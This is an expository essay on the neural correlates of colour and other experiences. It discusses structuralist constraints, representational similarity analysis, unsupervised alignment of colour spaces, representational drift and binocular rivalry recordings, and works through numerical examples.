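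The proof shows that suitable groups exist when the total state fixes the experience, but not that anyone can find them or describe them in physical terms without mentioning colours. The same reasoning applies to brain states alone. If externalism about experience is true, a clash may remain however brain states are divided, and disappear only when the surroundings and the past are included.

### Why no experiment can settle the matter by itself

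Every measurement of the brain is coarse, so identical readings never show that the total physical state was the same. Suppose an instrument gives identical readings on two occasions, but the person reports red on one and green on the other. The person may have made a mistake, or a better instrument might find a difference between the two brain states. Even if it found none, the states could still differ in ways too fine for it to detect or in a part of the brain it doesn't measure.

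An experiment can show that a particular measured state is not sufficient for an experience. Fink (2024) explains in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* that a hypothesis that neural events of a certain type always come with a certain experience goes beyond the data already collected, so new data can count against it. Someone who believes in supervenience can still accept each such failure and conclude that the description of the brain left something out.

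The reports are a further problem because speaking is a physical process. If someone says "red" on one occasion and "green" on another, their brain states must differ by the time they speak. Two identical total states could lead to different reports only if chance or a non-physical influence caused them to diverge afterwards. In the inverted spectrum, both people say "red", so an experimenter would see no conflict between their reports.

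A successful theory might give us reason to believe that one total physical state can go with two experiences, which measurement alone cannot do. Most physicists accept that two atoms of the same radioactive isotope, in exactly the same state, can decay at different times. No instrument has ruled out every hidden difference between the atoms. Physicists accept the claim largely because standard quantum theory, which includes no such difference, predicts so much so well. We have no comparably successful theory of consciousness that would give us a similar reason to accept the claim about experience.

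## The view that the mapping must preserve similarity

Knowing how many brain states go with each experience doesn't tell us which brain state goes with which experience. A one-to-one mapping from three brain states to red, green and blue stays one-to-one if we shuffle the colours. But some experiences are more alike than others. Seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green, and parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint. Müller's second axiom already required similar sensations to go with similar brain processes. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) turns this requirement into a test of proposed NCCs.

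The test is meant to exclude brain activity that correlates with an experience without being its basis. Such activity might regularly come just before the experience, or be a side effect of whatever produces it. Fink and colleagues call it a merely statistical correlate, as opposed to an "NCC proper".

### Experiences as positions in a structure

Fink and colleagues' position, neurophenomenal structuralism, combines two claims. The first is that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the experience it is. For example, the philosopher Austen Clark, whom they quote, describes orange as a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow, and complementary to turquoise. The second claim is that neural states stand in matching relations. If both claims are true, the proper correlate of colour experience must have states whose similarities match those among colours, a requirement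 Fink and colleagues call the structural similarity constraint.

The relations within two systems can match even if the systems don't share properties. On a weather map, the lines are closer together where air pressure changes more sharply over distance, but the paper itself doesn't have those pressure differences. Likewise, the neural state for red need not be red, but it should be more like the neural state for orange than like the one for green.

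Researchers represent similarities among experiences in a quality space, where more dissimilar experiences lie further apart. Colours need at least three dimensions, usually hue, saturation and lightness. Some researchers build the space from people's ratings of how different two colours look. Others measure which stimuli people can tell apart, the method that *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (Poom, 2026) associates with quality-space theory. Different methods give somewhat different spaces, and Fink and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which is right.

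The claim about relations leads to holism. If red's place among all the colours makes it the experience it is, no isolated neural state can be sufficient for red. Fink and colleagues therefore tell researchers to find the correlate of the whole colour space before asking which of its states corresponds to a particular red. Chalmers's definition already requires a system with a state for each member of a phenomenal family, but holism adds that the other members help determine what each experience is.

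### What the mapping has to preserve

Supervenience does not require the mapping to preserve similarity. A brain could have almost identical states for red and green but very different states for red and orange. Experience would still supervene on that brain as long as each state always came with the same colour experience. Fink argued in 2024 that predicting what an experience is like, and not just whether one occurs, requires a stronger relation than supervenience. For example, if the mapping preserves similarity and a new brain state lies between those for red and yellow, a researcher can reasonably guess that the person sees orange.

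Fink calls the resulting view direct neurophenomenal structuralism. In a direct version, relations among neural states match relations among experiences, with nothing in between. In an indirect version, the match depends on something else, such as the objects that the neural states represent. An indirect version based on the light that surfaces reflect has difficulty with colour. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but comparing the reflected light suggests that blue is closer to green.

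To state the requirement exactly, let f be the mapping from brain states to experiences. Let d_N(x, y) be the distance between brain states x and y, and d_P(a, b) the dissimilarity between experiences a and b. The strictest condition is that, for some positive number k and every pair of brain states,

d_N(x, y) = k · d_P(f(x), f(y)).

This rules out a many-to-one mapping. If x and y give the same red, the right-hand side is zero, so the distance between x and y must be zero. But the distance between different states is greater than zero, so x and y must be the same state.

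Fink and colleagues do not want that result, because people go on seeing colours as before after some of their neurons die. They expect a "surjective homomorphism" from brain states to experiences, meaning a mapping that preserves relations and reaches every experience in the domain, but may send several brain states to one experience. We can allow for this by comparing groups of brain states. Let D_N(a, b) be the distance between the average brain state for experience a and the average for experience b. A mapping then preserves the order of similarities if

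D_N(a, b) < D_N(c, d) whenever d_P(a, b) < d_P(c, d).

In words, if red and orange look more alike than red and green, their average brain states must also be closer together.

### An example with four colours

Suppose a person rates how different four colours look, from 0 for identical to 100 for as different as possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
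|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 30 | 78 | 60 |
| Orange | 30 | 0 | 52 | 70 |
| Green | 78 | 52 | 0 | 55 |
| Blue | 60 | 70 | 55 | 0 |

We then record two neurons in each of two brain areas, X and Y. In area X, their average firing rates are (1, 6) for red, (4, 8) for orange, (9, 5) for green and (5, 1) for blue. In area Y they are, in the same order, (10, 30), (32, 10), (28, 30) and (8, 6). We can plot each pair of rates as a point on a graph and measure the distance between any two colours. The distance between red and orange in area X is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The ranks in brackets run from the most similar pair to the least similar.

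| Pair | Judged dissimilarity | Distance in area X | Distance in area Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 30 (1) | 3.6 (1) | 29.7 (5) |
| Orange and green | 52 (2) | 5.8 (3) | 20.4 (2) |
| Green and blue | 55 (3) | 5.7 (2) | 31.2 (6) |
| Red and blue | 60 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 24.1 (3) |
| Orange and blue | 70 (5) | 7.1 (5) | 24.3 (4) |
| Red and green | 78 (6) | 8.1 (6) | 18.0 (1) |

Area X preserves the order except that two pairs with adjacent ranks are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement as 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. S is 2 for area X, which gives a correlation of 0.94, and 52 for area Y, which gives −0.49. A structuralist would therefore prefer X as the correlate of colour experience.

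Yet area Y separates the colours better. Its closest two colours are 18 units apart, while the furthest two in X are only 8.1 apart. A decoder is a statistical model trained, in this case, to infer the colour from the recording. If the neurons in both areas were equally noisy, it would make fewer mistakes with Y. So an area can carry a lot of information about colours without preserving the similarities people experience between them.

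This comparison is the core of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. Researchers make one table of distances from brain responses and another from judgments, then correlate the two. The pairs are not independent, because each colour appears in three of them, so researchers usually test the result by repeatedly shuffling the labels on the brain responses and recalculating the correlation. Four colours can be labelled in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match has at least a 1 in 24 chance of arising from shuffling, and real studies need more stimuli.

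### Colour in the visual cortex

Fink and colleagues illustrate their constraint with an fMRI experiment from *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2009). Five people looked at patterns in eight hues, equally spaced around a circle in a standard colour space and matched in lightness. They also looked for a white K followed by a black K in a stream of letters at the centre of the screen, a task meant to keep their attention steady.

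When Brouwer and Heeger pooled the data from all five people, a decoder identified the hue correctly 93% of the time from responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It was correct 73% of the time with V4 and 48% with VO1, an area further forward. Chance was 12.5%. Brouwer and Heeger then reduced each area's responses to the two dimensions along which the responses varied most. In V4 the eight hues formed a ring in the correct order, and in VO1 they did so with one exception. In V1 the responses to each hue clustered more tightly, but neighbouring clusters did not always belong to similar hues. V1 was therefore somewhat like area Y in the example, and V4 like area X.

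A second analysis supported the same conclusion. Brouwer and Heeger fitted a model of colour responses with one hue left out, then used the model to identify that hue. In V1, accuracy fell from 81% for hues included in the fitting to 45% for hues left out, but it hardly changed in V4 and VO1. The pattern for orange apparently lies between those for red and yellow in V4 but not in V1, so a model fitted to V4 responses without orange can estimate the missing pattern from its neighbours.

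Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the correlate of colour experience and that V1 is probably a merely statistical correlate. Their claim is comparative, since V4 does not match the colour space perfectly. They also allow for theories that place consciousness partly in the frontal cortex. On those theories, the frontal cortex would either repeat the same colour structure or enable experience without determining which colour the person sees.

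The evidence against V1 depends on the instrument, because an fMRI voxel merges the activity of many neurons. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports imaging the surface of monkeys' visual cortex directly. Patches of cortex that preferred different hues lay in hue order in V2 as well as V4, and decoding improved from V1 to V2 to V4, the opposite of the human result. The human experiment also relied on a standard colour space instead of asking people how similar the hues looked. *Can qualia be geometric?* treats that space as only approximately perceptual, and proposes measuring the structure of people's colour experience from their own judgments of pairs.

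The task can also change the neural distances. In a 2013 follow-up, the same researchers tried a different colour space and, as Fink and colleagues note, V4 again matched better than V1, V2 or V3. But when people named the colours, the responses in V4 and VO1 grouped more strongly into colour categories than when another task diverted their attention. Either the colours looked different during naming, or the patterns reflected something besides how they looked. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, found a related effect by comparing computer vision models with brain responses to colour. Nearly all the models matched the responses better when people only looked than when they also had to report. A structuralist who wants to match experience alone has to separate experience from the effects of the task.

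Colour is the best-studied case, but researchers have applied the same approach to other senses. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (Smith, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that neural distances often track judged similarity. The neural space for musical pitch, for example, seems to have a circular component.

### Matching each person's brain with their own judgments

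If experience has the same structure as some part of the brain, people who experience similarities differently should differ in the structure of their brain activity. Testing this requires similarity judgments and brain data from the same people. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, used a public dataset with both. Eight people had viewed thousands of photographs in a powerful fMRI scanner. Each had also spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together.

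For each person, Chong and colleagues took all 4,950 pairs of the 100 photographs and correlated their distances in the circle with the similarity of the brain responses across 19 visual areas. The rank correlation averaged 0.146 and was statistically significant in all eight people. The average rose to 0.198 when they replaced the measured responses with those predicted by a model trained on the same person's scans, perhaps because the predictions contain less noise.

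These correlations are small, but the comparison was demanding. Both measurements are noisy, and the analysis combined areas where a structuralist would expect a match with areas, such as V1, where they would not. People may also have grouped the photographs by what they showed, such as animals or food, rather than by how they looked. The low correlations therefore do not refute the view, but they give it little support beyond showing that the two structures are related.

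Differences between people are a more direct test. The models preserved the differences between the eight people's brain responses well, but two people who arranged the photographs alike did not reliably have similar models. Chong and colleagues could make the models reflect the differences in judgments by training them further on estimates of each person's judgments. That may help engineers reconstruct images from brain activity, but it does not show that the brain already had the matching structure.

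### Comparing people without assuming that red matches red

Researchers who use RSA assume they already know which items correspond. In the four-colour example, we compared the judged distance between red and orange with the neural distance between the states labelled red and orange. If we compare two people this way, we assume that a red stimulus gives both the same experience, which is the point in question.

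*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) avoided the assumption by aligning the structures without labels, searching for the pairing of items that makes the two sets of distances agree best. We can do this by hand for area X. We divide the judgments and the neural distances by their respective largest values, then try all 24 ways of pairing the four neural states with the four colours. For each, we add up the squared differences over the six pairs of colours. The correct pairing gives the smallest total, 0.008, so the distances alone are enough to identify the colours in this example. The next best, which swaps red with orange and green with blue, gives 0.048.

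With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, so nobody can try them all. Kawakita and colleagues used a method that allows partial matches. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* gives the quantity that the method minimises as

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between colours i and j for one group of people, and D′ₖₗ is the dissimilarity between colours k and l for the other. Γᵢₖ is roughly the probability that colour i in the first group corresponds to colour k in the second. The sum is small when matched colours have similar distances to the other colours in their respective groups.

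The data came from an online experiment with 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour blind, most of them probably with a red–green deficiency. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible colour pairs. These were too few ratings to build a colour space for an individual, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared 20 random pairs of groups.

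| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | Correct colour among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

An ordinary correlation would not have shown much of this difference. In one comparison between a typical and a colour-blind group, the two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.66, but the alignment failed, probably because reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical one. In simulations, structures that correlated at about 0.7 could align almost perfectly or no better than chance.

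These results come from the pooled colour judgments of groups of people, not from measurements of their brains. They show that colour similarities are distinctive enough to identify most colours at least approximately. They do not show that any two individuals have the same colour space, because pooling hides individual differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgments before individuals could be compared reliably.

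### Symmetrical quality spaces

If a quality space is symmetrical, the similarities within it cannot determine which experience is which. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue sat at the corners of a perfect square. We could rotate the square into four positions, or flip it over and rotate it into four more, without changing any distance. Eight mappings from neural states to colours would therefore preserve similarity equally well, including one that swaps red and green. The psychologist Stephen Palmer made a similar objection in 1999, arguing that similarity judgments can fix colour experiences only up to an isomorphism.

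The eight hues that Brouwer and Heeger used are equally spaced around a circle, so 16 mappings preserve all the distances between them. The ring in V4 shows that neighbouring hues have neighbouring patterns, but not which pattern goes with red. The researchers knew that only because they had recorded which hue was on the screen.

Structuralists can reply that the full colour space is asymmetrical. People can distinguish more shades in some regions than in others, and the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. In the four-colour example, all six distances differ, so only one mapping preserves them exactly. The study by Kawakita and colleagues supports this reply, because the correct colour was usually among the method's top five choices. If the space of 93 colours had been nearly symmetrical, the method should often have matched one group's reds with the other's greens.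 An inverted spectrum that kept all the similarities would be hard to fit into a space like this.

The reply works for colour, but not for every family of experiences. Being conscious and not being conscious form a family with only two members and one distance between them. Any two distinct neural states match that structure, and they match it equally well if they are swapped. Fink and colleagues accept that their constraint may not help choose between mappings in very simple domains, such as feeling hungry or full.

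Symmetry is a bigger problem for the claim that relations make an experience what it is than for the claim that neural correlates must preserve similarity. In the perfect square, red and green would be different experiences even though they had exactly the same pattern of distances to the other colours. A researcher looking for an NCC can still use stimuli and reports to match neural states to experiences, and use similarity as a further check.

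### Which neural relations count

Another objection is that a structural match is too easy to find. Suppose each colour has its own neural state. We can then define the neural "distance" between two states as the judged dissimilarity of their colours, and the mapping will preserve similarity perfectly, whatever the neurons are doing. The mathematician Max Newman made a general form of this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If any relation is allowed, the claim that a collection of things has a certain structure implies little more than how many things it contains.

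Nobody would accept a distance defined that way, but less obvious versions can arise in practice. After pooling their sessions, Brouwer and Heeger had about 4,500 voxels in V1. With that many voxels and only eight hues, a researcher can always find two sets of voxel weights that place the hues exactly on a ring, in any order, unless one hue's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Brouwer and Heeger found pairs of dimensions in V1 with the hues in nearly the right order, but the best pair accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the responses, against about 11% for the first pair. They also reported a fairly high score for hue order in MT+, a motion area, but dismissed it as an artefact because the centres of the clusters almost coincided.

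Fink and colleagues answer that colour space is complex and asymmetrical, so an arbitrary brain area is unlikely to share its structure. This is right only if researchers decide how to measure neural distance before they look for a match. Fink and colleagues require neural states to preserve the grouping of experiences "in some respect", which leaves the choice of measure open.

Brouwer and Heeger restricted the choice by using the dimensions with the most variation. This is a sensible rule for an experimenter, but the largest variations may not be the ones that matter for experience. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* instead keeps the dimensions from which colour or shape is easiest to decode, to remove signals that carry no information about the colour or shape under study but still affect the distances in standard RSA. Using the labels to choose dimensions makes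 a match easier to find, so researchers then need to test the match on data that played no part in the choice. The test with left-out hues is useful for this reason, since weights fitted to seven hues will not necessarily put the eighth in the right place.

Proponents of IIT would look at different relations. In *Of maps and grids* (2021), Grasso, Haun and Tononi simulated two simple systems that turn an eye towards a spot of light. Each has seven receptors, seven middle units and four muscle units. Neighbouring middle units are weakly connected in the "grid" and unconnected in the "map". Both systems respond to the spot's position in nearly the same way and move the eye equally well, so comparing their activity patterns would show almost the same structure. But Grasso and colleagues argue that only the grid has a cause-effect structure that could explain why visual space feels extended.

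The simulation cannot test that claim, because nobody can ask either system what it experiences. It does show that which systems pass the structural test can depend on whether the test compares similarities in activity or causal connections. A structuralist needs an independent reason for choosing between them, such as evidence that changing a particular neural relation changes how similar two experiences seem.

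### What relations may leave out

Some philosophers think that experiences have intrinsic qualities, which do not depend on relations to anything else. On this view, red is similar to orange because of what each is like, and someone who had only ever seen one colour could still know how it looked. Fink and colleagues reply that science has no way to identify such a quality apart from its relations. They argue that a person who had only ever experienced one colour could not know which colour it was. They also cite David Papineau's point that people may confuse two similar blues shown one after the other, yet can tell them apart when they are side by side. This suggests that people are better at comparing colours than at recognising them individually.

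But these are points about how people identify experiences, and a quality might exist even if nobody could identify it without comparisons. Fink and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They sympathise with the claim that relations are all there is to an experience, but mainly defend the weaker claim that researchers can use relations to identify experiences. People who believe that experiences have intrinsic qualities can accept both the weaker claim and the constraint on NCCs, because they agree that experiences resemble one another.

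The two sides disagree more sharply about colour blindness. Holists think that a person who cannot distinguish red from green has a different colour space, so every colour, including blue, looks different to them. Those who believe in intrinsic qualities can say that blue looks the same to everyone and only its relations to reds and greens differ. The failed alignment between typical and colour-blind groups fits both accounts, since both predict different patterns of similarity.

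Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful alignment as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two people to have the same experiences. They note that large language models can also produce colour similarities that align with those of people, and do not conclude that the models see colours. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, uses the same example to argue against the claim that a shared structure shows that people have the same colour experiences. The neuroscientist Andreas Bartels, who helped to predict the colours people were seeing from their brain responses, told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that such results cannot show how it feels to see red.

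A structuralist could say that language models match only a small part of the structure. Colours are also related to emotions, sounds and positions in space, and the parts of a person's total experience relate to one another. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) try to combine relations between experiences with relations among the parts of a single experience. Adding relations makes an accidental match less likely, but someone could still object that a system could have all the relations and feel nothing.

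IIT falls between the two sides. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, agree with structuralists that all quality is structure, but locate that structure inside each experience. On their account, red feels the way it does because of its own internal distinctions and relations, and would feel that way even to someone who had never seen another colour. They admit that people cannot find these distinctions and relations in redness by introspection, and suggest using similarity judgments to work out what they might be. This remains a proposal until someone describes the internal structure of red and shows that it predicts how similar red looks to other colours.

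## Evidence on how many brain states go with an experience

Researchers who compare similarities among colours with similarities among brain states usually average many brain responses to each colour. Single responses vary around that average, even when the same person looks at the same colour twice within a minute. This variation suggests that many brain states go with one experience, provided that the experience stays the same, which few experiments have checked.

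### Changing responses to an unchanging stimulus

When an animal sees the same picture repeatedly, the number of times a neuron in its visual cortex fires varies from one showing to the next. The variance of this count is typically about as large as its mean. A neuron that fires ten times per showing on average therefore has a standard deviation of about three, so counts of seven and thirteen are both ordinary.

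The variability does fall when a stimulus appears, a finding that *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) credits to Churchland and colleagues. In 2010 they compared 14 sets of recordings from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats. Variability fell in every set, even where the average firing rate hardly changed. A stimulus therefore narrows the range of states the cortex can be in, but does not limit it to one. Variability also fell in anaesthetised animals, which presumably saw nothing, so a narrower range of states does not show that experience is steadier.

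These experiments assumed that the same picture looked the same each time. They did not measure experience, and the assumption may be wrong. In 1996, Kenneth Britten and colleagues studied monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Some clouds had no overall direction, but the monkeys still had to choose one. A neuron in the motion area MT tended to fire slightly more when the monkey chose that neuron's preferred direction. Given one trial of each choice, an observer could use a typical neuron's firing to tell which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A small part of the variation in firing between trials therefore goes with a difference in what the monkey judged, and perhaps in what it saw. The judgement may also feed back and alter the firing. Most of the variation has no known counterpart in experience.

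### Representational drift

Even the average response to a stimulus can change over days and weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, as mice sniffed the same odours over several weeks. On any one day, the responses differed enough between odours to tell them apart. But a decoder trained on the first day's responses performed close to chance after 32 days. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stop the drift.

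If an odour smelled the same to the mice on both days, many states of piriform cortex go with one smell. But mice can't report whether it did, and they might keep avoiding an odour whose smell had slowly changed. It may also be that piriform cortex is not the correlate of smell, and that a later stage turns its drifting responses into a stable state.

Similar evidence comes from people. Zvi Roth and Elisha Merriam (2023) used the same fMRI dataset as Chong and colleagues, which covers many months of scanning. They fitted a model of V1 responses to one session and found that it predicted responses in other sessions less well the further apart the sessions were. Participants reported whether they had seen each photograph before, which tests recognition rather than whether the photographs looked the same. Few people could say whether a colour looks exactly as it did ten months ago.

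The dissimilarities between the V1 responses to different photographs, however, stayed much the same throughout. Daniel Deitch and colleagues had found something similar in 2021 at the level of single neurons. In mice that watched the same films repeatedly, neurons in six visual areas changed their responses over minutes and days, but the relations among the population's activity patterns remained stable. If we identify brain states by which neurons fire, we will count many states for each photograph, but we may count only one if we identify them by how much they differ from one another.

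This gives some support to the view of Fink and colleagues, who expect a structure-preserving mapping to be many-to-one. It isn't evidence that V1 is the neural correlate, because an area that only passes on visual information would also need to keep different photographs distinct.

### Different circuits with the same output

Variability and drift concern a brain's activity, but two circuits can also produce the same activity even though their parts work differently. The standard demonstration comes from a small group of neurons that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. These neurons fire in a fixed, repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm.

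Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) built a computer model of this circuit with three model neurons. Each neuron came in a few versions with different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through its membrane, and each connection between neurons could have one of several strengths. They simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits in all. About 450,000 of them, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm whose timing fell within the ranges measured in real lobsters. Some of these successful circuits had a strong connection where others had a weak one, but still produced a suitable rhythm because other differences in the circuit compensated.

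Aizawa's example of different currents and resistances that give the same voltage makes the same point, but the parts in this study are models of real neurons. The study neither measured experience nor assumed there was any. The output that stayed constant was a stomach rhythm, so the study shows only that nervous systems built in many different ways can do the same job. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same is true of the circuits behind seeing red.

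The result also depends on what counts as a brain state. The 450,000 circuits are all in roughly the same state if a state is a pattern of firing, so the mapping is not many-to-one, but they are in 450,000 different states if a state includes the ion channels and connections. Proponents of IIT would have to count at least some of those differences, because a cause-effect structure depends on what the neurons would do in other circumstances. In later experiments, real crab circuits with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures broke down in different ways when heated. Circuits that match under one set of conditions may therefore lack the full match in functional organisation that Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance requires.

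### Noise or several brain states

Haynes points out that all evidence of this kind is hard to interpret, because current methods are not precise enough to tell variation in the brain's response from variation caused by the measurement. Suppose a person looks at a picture of a dog many times while a scanner measures the response of two voxels. Plotted on a graph, the responses form a cloud of points. They may differ because each voxel mixes the cells that respond to the dog with thousands that don't, and because background rhythms in the body affect the signal. Or the brain may really produce a slightly different pattern each time the person sees the dog, which Haynes would count as multiple realisation.

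Two instruments recording the same tissue at the same moment would help. Let s be the average response to the dog, b the brain's own departure from that average on one trial, and m₁ and m₂ the errors of the two instruments. Their readings are

x₁ = s + b + m₁ and x₂ = s + b + m₂.

If the two instruments' errors are unrelated to each other and to b, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ over many trials equals the variance of b. For example, if each instrument's readings have a variance of 10 and the covariance is 6, then 6 of that variance comes from the brain and 4 from the instrument. If the whole cloud were instrument error, the covariance would be zero. The instruments must not share a source of error, such as head movements.

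Electrodes remove much of this doubt because a nearby neuron's spikes are usually easy to detect, so the scatter in spike counts is mostly real. But the scatter could still be unrelated to the experience, just as the state of motor cortex can vary while someone looks at a dog. To show that two states of the *correlate* go with one experience, a researcher would have to record individual spikes from most of the neurons in the candidate area while a person compares each showing with the last and reports any difference. The researcher would then stimulate the neurons to replace one trial's pattern with another's. If the person noticed nothing, while larger changes to the same neurons did alter what they saw, the two patterns would be good candidates for two states with one experience. Nobody can yet record or control human neurons on that scale. Even if this experiment succeeded, James could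 reply that the experience had changed too little to notice.

### Recordings during binocular rivalry

Other experiments hold the stimulus constant while the experience changes, and look for brain activity that also stays constant. The best known are the binocular rivalry recordings that Nikos Logothetis and colleagues made in monkeys from 1989 onwards. As Chalmers describes them, the monkeys first learned to press a different bar for each kind of image, such as horizontal or vertical stripes. The researchers then showed a different image to each eye and treated the bar presses as reports of what the monkey saw, so they measured experience as far as is possible in an animal.

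When a monkey signalled that it saw horizontal stripes, many V1 neurons that prefer vertical stripes kept firing. Only about 20% of neurons in V1 and neighbouring V2 changed their firing with the reported image, compared with roughly 40% in V4 and MT. The share was about 90% in inferior temporal cortex, which lies further along the visual pathway and responds to whole objects. *A new no-report paradigm* (Hesse and Tsao, 2020) cites the 90% figure from Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997).

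The researchers measured only a few V1 neurons at a time, but some of those followed the percept, so the state of V1 as a whole differed between seeing horizontal and seeing vertical. Most single V1 neurons, however, do not reliably indicate which image the monkey sees, which makes V1 a weak candidate for the correlate of that difference. Temporal cortex is a better candidate. If it is the correlate, each of its states would go with only one experience, although we cannot tell from recordings of separate neurons whether one state or many go with each image.

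The results also depend on the instrument. In 2008, Alexander Maier and colleagues studied monkeys' V1 with both electrodes and fMRI while an image disappeared from the monkeys' awareness. The fMRI signal dropped clearly, but the neurons' firing hardly changed. Either method alone would have led researchers to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether V1 activity follows the percept.

More recent work has not settled the role of V1. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* states that some macaque V1 neurons respond less to their preferred image when the monkey reports not seeing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding in macaque V1*, used a stronger method of hiding an image, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a person from seeing an image shown to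 the other. V1 neurons became less selective for the orientation of the hidden image, especially neurons that receive signals from both eyes. But the changing pattern may simply act like a reduction in the image's contrast. If so, the weaker responses would help explain why the image is invisible, but they would not be the correlate of seeing it.

Pressing a bar has its own neural causes, so activity that tracks a monkey's reports might reflect reporting instead of seeing. Instead of using reports, Hesse and Tsao inferred what the monkeys saw from their eye movements while recording from face-responsive patches of temporal cortex. Many of the neurons still tracked the image the monkeys saw. Smith likewise concludes that experiments without reports largely agree with those that use them, although frontal activity seems more closely tied to the task. But Hesse and Tsao could also decode the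 suppressed image from the same population of neurons, so even in temporal cortex the activity did not represent only the visible image.

### Colour flicker that nobody sees

If a light alternates quickly between red and green of equal brightness, people see one steady, fused colour. Moshe Gur and Max Snodderly (1997) recorded from colour-sensitive neurons in the V1 of alert monkeys during this kind of flicker. The neurons kept following the alternation, firing more for one colour than the other. The evidence that the colours fuse comes from people's reports, and Gur and Snodderly assumed that monkeys see the fused colour too.

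Suppose the fused colour is yellow. From one moment to the next, V1 alternates between a "red" state and a "green" state while the person sees yellow, so two V1 states go with one experience. But the "red" state also occurs when the person looks at a steady red light and sees red, so the same V1 state goes with yellow on one occasion and red on another. At this grain, the relation between V1 states and experienced colours is neither one-to-one nor many-to-one.

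The clash disappears if we define a state of V1 as its activity over a fifth of a second, because the alternating pattern is then a separate state that goes only with yellow. So the result counts against V1's moment-to-moment activity as the correlate of colour experience, but not against every way of defining a V1 state. Crick and Koch used it to argue that the correlate lies outside V1, and a later stage that smooths out the flicker would explain the result more simply.

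In 1996, Sheng He and colleagues reported related evidence from people who could say what they saw. Surrounding a striped patch with similar patches made it so hard to make out that participants could not tell which way its stripes ran. Staring at the patch still made them less sensitive to stripes of the same orientation afterwards, so some neurons must have registered the orientation. The researchers measured the experience and inferred the neural activity, the reverse of the flicker study. Their result shows that a brain can carry information about a feature the person doesn't experience, but not whether the V1 state as a whole was the same as when the stripes were visible.

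### Seen and unseen faces in the same neurons

Temporal cortex seemed free of such problems until October 2026, when Janis Hesse, Doris Tsao and colleagues posted a preprint on faces. Starr (2026) describes the method in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality 15 Times a Second*. Two macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens, so that each eye could receive a different picture. The researchers showed a face to one eye, then left it in place and suddenly showed another face to the other eye. Human volunteers given the same display reported seeing only the new face. The monkeys gave no reports, so the researchers assumed that they also saw only the new face.

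The researchers had first shown each face alone and recorded the pattern of neural activity it produced. When both faces were present but only one was visible, the neurons alternated between the two patterns, with each lasting roughly 60 milliseconds, according to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026). This happened in both inferotemporal and prefrontal cortex, while the percept presumably stayed the same. The researchers could reconstruct both the hidden face and the visible one from the neural activity.

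*Time-Division Multiplexing* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a software design paper that borrows the idea, gives further figures from the preprint. The two patterns typically lasted about 64 and 59 milliseconds, so activity switched between them about 16 times a second. The neurons' preferences among facial features stayed roughly the same in both phases, but they responded to those features about 1.21 times as strongly for the visible face. Switching was only partly synchronised across areas.

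The table shows the result for the two faces, A and B. Its last row shows what should happen if they swap places.

| What the eyes receive | Pattern in the recorded neurons | What people report |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | A |
| B alone | B | B |
| A, then B added in the other eye | A and B in turn | B |
| B, then A added in the other eye | A and B in turn | A |

If a brain state is defined as 60 milliseconds of activity, pattern A goes with seeing A when A is alone and with seeing B when A is hidden. The relation is therefore one-to-many, at least for these neurons at this grain. Lengthening the state to a second, which worked for the colour flicker, does not help here, because the last two rows would then have the same state, "A and B in turn", but different experiences. An observer could tell them apart only by using the difference in response strength or some other small feature of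 the activity, or by looking at another part of the brain.

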